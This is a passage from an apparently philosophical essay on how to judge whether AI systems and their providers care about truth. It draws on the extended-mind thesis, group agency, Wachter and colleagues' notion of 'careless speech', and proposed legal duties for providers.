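In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers offered a test for when an outside object becomes part of a mind. In their example, Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. It matters that the notebook is always within reach, that he trusts it automatically and that he endorsed the entry when he wrote it down.

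A search engine meets these conditions poorly. The model doesn't always use it and has never endorsed the pages it returns. Claude Opus also rejected most of the wrong passages in *ClashEval*, so it didn't trust them automatically. Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would usually fail their test. But their test is the wrong one for this purpose. It requires automatic trust, while a fact-checking desk is useful because it doesn't trust what it receives. Otto's automatic trust makes his notebook more like a memory, but it also means that he will walk to the wrong street if he copied the address wrongly.

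Group agents are a closer comparison. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can hold views that don't simply match those of its members. Suppose three editors must decide whether to publish a claim based on a leaked document. Each thinks they should publish only if the document is genuine and states the claim.

| | Is the document genuine? | Does it state the claim? | Publish? |
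|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Editor B | Yes | No | No |
| Editor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three editors think the paper shouldn't publish the claim, so if they vote only on publication, it doesn't. But if they vote on each question and act on the results, the paper publishes it. The editors' opinions are the same in both cases, so someone who wants to know how the paper treats evidence has to look at its procedures. The same is true of a system with several models and checkers, since its designers have to choose how to combine the separate verdicts.

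List and Pettit hold that an agent must have goals, act on them and keep its views reasonably consistent over time, so a procedure for combining votes is not enough by itself. A company can plausibly meet these requirements, but it is doubtful that a language model connected to a search engine can. The comparison therefore gives a reason to assess the system's procedures as a whole, and a better reason to hold the company responsible for them.

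### Where the system ends

If we count the parts around a model, we have to decide where to stop. Suppose a user looks up every answer in a reference work before she believes it. With the same numbers as in the table of checks, she would accept 66.5% of true claims and 7% of false ones, so she and the model together have a J of 0.595, the same as a system with a built-in check. She would get the same J with a program that affirmed 70% of claims at random. If we include her checking, every model would count as sensitive to truth, and so would the random program.

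One proposal is to count as part of the system only what can change an answer before its release. This includes a search engine and a checker that can block a sentence. It excludes the user, who acts afterwards, and a program that scores answers for a log. A link attached to a finished sentence doesn't count by itself, because it helps the reader check the sentence but doesn't change it.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, reproduce Google's description of a Gemini button that searches the web for content with which to assess an answer. Google warned that the feature could mark a statement as having a match when the content contradicted it. If the user has to press the button after reading the answer, the check doesn't count towards the system's sensitivity to truth. It would count if the same software ran automatically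 and corrected the answer before she saw it. The distinction matters because a user who never presses the button gets an unchecked answer.

The proposal needs amending. A part should qualify only if its power to change the answer depends on evidence about the claim. Otherwise, the coin toss and the filter for swear words would qualify. The proposal should also cover only what happens between the question and the answer. Training changes answers too, but it happens before release, so without this limit even a bare model would get credit for every correction people made to its training text.

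The third amendment is that "release" has to be relative to a listener. In *Mata v. Avianca*, ChatGPT released its invented cases to the lawyers, and the lawyers released them to the court. The rule is to exclude any checking that the listener does herself, so the same model belongs to a different system for each audience. The lawyers' checking counts as part of the system for the judge, because it should have happened before the filing reached him, but not for the lawyers themselves. This also fits the example of a student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT. Hicks, Humphries and Slater suggest that the student is the bullshitter, since he wants the marker to believe the essay and doesn't care whether it is true.

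Corrections after release are a harder case. A newspaper that prints corrections seems to care more about truth than one that doesn't, even though a correction can't help someone who read only the original story. OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts a day after publishing them. The withdrawal came too late to count in favour of the system that released them, but it is some evidence that the company cares about truth.

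### The provider

A provider, the company that builds and offers a system, has purposes, can gather evidence about its product and can change the product in response. The machine may lack purposes and these abilities. List and Pettit set similar conditions for holding a group responsible: it must face a morally important choice, be able to judge the options and control which one it takes. Language Log called ChatGPT's output bullshit "by proxy". ChatGPT would most obviously be the provider's proxy, though in some cases it is the user's.

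Hicks, Humphries and Slater also warn, in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* (Scientific American), that attributing agency to programs may shift blame away from the people who use and program them. They object to the word "hallucination" on these grounds, but "bullshitter" has the same drawback because it also describes the program as if it were at fault. Their phrase "bullshit machine" is better in this respect because people expect a machine to have a maker.

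Wachter and colleagues explicitly hold providers responsible. They call the problem careless speech, meaning speech that lacks appropriate care for truth, and attribute it to providers' decisions, not to the model's intentions. They argue that a model without any constraints would produce only bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but that current models don't, because providers have added training and guardrails that aim partly at truth. Truth then competes with other goals, such as helpfulness, profit and winning customers.

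In their definition, careless speech is text that answers a factual prompt, that a reasonable user would take as factual, and that has at least one of these defects:

- it contains errors or inventions;
- it draws on sources from mainly one viewpoint;
- it leaves out vital context;
- it doesn't signal uncertainty;
- it gives no references;
- it gives references that aren't based on the works they name;
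- it summarises its sources inaccurately.

Adding search to a system doesn't clear it of the charge of indifference. In December 2023, Wachter and colleagues asked Bing why the former British prime minister Boris Johnson had been indicted, though he never had been. Bing described a scandal and linked to a *Financial Times* article about the troubles of both Johnson and Donald Trump, apparently confusing the two men. A working search and a real source did not prevent the error, and the false premise in the question may have contributed to it.

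The definition is useful as a list of things to look for, but it doesn't separate careful providers from careless ones. An answer with a single error counts as careless speech, however much the provider did to prevent it, and so does a correct answer without a reference. Wachter and colleagues hold that the design of language models makes careless speech inevitable. If so, its presence can't show that a particular provider took too little care. In ordinary usage, a doctor can make a mistake without being careless, and to judge whether she was careless, we need to know what precautions she took.

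A better test is whether the provider's decisions depend on evidence about truth. In the earlier invented example, the checker would prevent about 94 false statements and lose 22 true ones out of 1,000 claims, half of them true. A company might still have a good reason to leave the checker out, such as when a missing answer would be dangerous. But if the company would leave it out whatever the tests found, because users prefer a product that always answers, then the company is indifferent to truth in much the same sense as the model that gives the same birthday whatever the facts.

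Testing the provider for indifference can give a different result from testing the system. A company that cares only about money might still build a highly truth-sensitive product because its customers pay for accuracy. Another might sincerely want to inform people but release a poor product because it never measured how often false claims got through. Users have most reason to care about the current product, but regulators also have to consider the next version, which depends on how the company makes decisions.

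Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty for providers to reduce careless speech. They find that European law imposes few duties to tell the truth, and that these mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or state bodies. The most promising precedent they identify is a ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google was liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. Defamation has a victim who can sue, but the harms of careless speech are small, spread over many people and hard to measure, and someone who learns a slightly wrong account of a historical event, for example, may never know that she has grounds to complain.

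A summary from the University of Oxford (2024) outlines what the duty would mean in practice. Providers would be open about their training data and their models' limitations, explain how they fine-tune the models, and build fact checking and confidence scores into the outputs. Disclosure helps outsiders judge a system but doesn't change its answers. Confidence scores help only if they match how often the answers are right. A legal requirement to have a fact-checker could be as easy to meet as Fisher's definition, since a company could install one that almost never blocks anything. A better rule would require providers to measure and publish how often their systems assert true and false claims in each subject, with an outside body choosing the claims.

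The proposed duty would also require providers to emphasise plurality and representative sources. That makes sense for a philosophical dispute, where a system trained mostly on Western texts may leave out whole traditions. On a settled factual question, including more views could make a system repeat false claims more often. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that people can reasonably disagree about whether an output is careless speech, and they want providers to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. A law with penalties would need a narrower definition of careless speech. It could sensibly start with fabricated references and misquoted sources, which a court can check without deciding contested questions of history or medicine.

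Such a law would also have to deal with products that several companies build together. One company may train the model, a second supply the search engine and a third put both into an app for patients. If the third company turns search off to save money, and the app then recommends a drug that regulators have since withdrawn, most of the blame belongs to that company, provided the model's developer had told it what turning search off would do.
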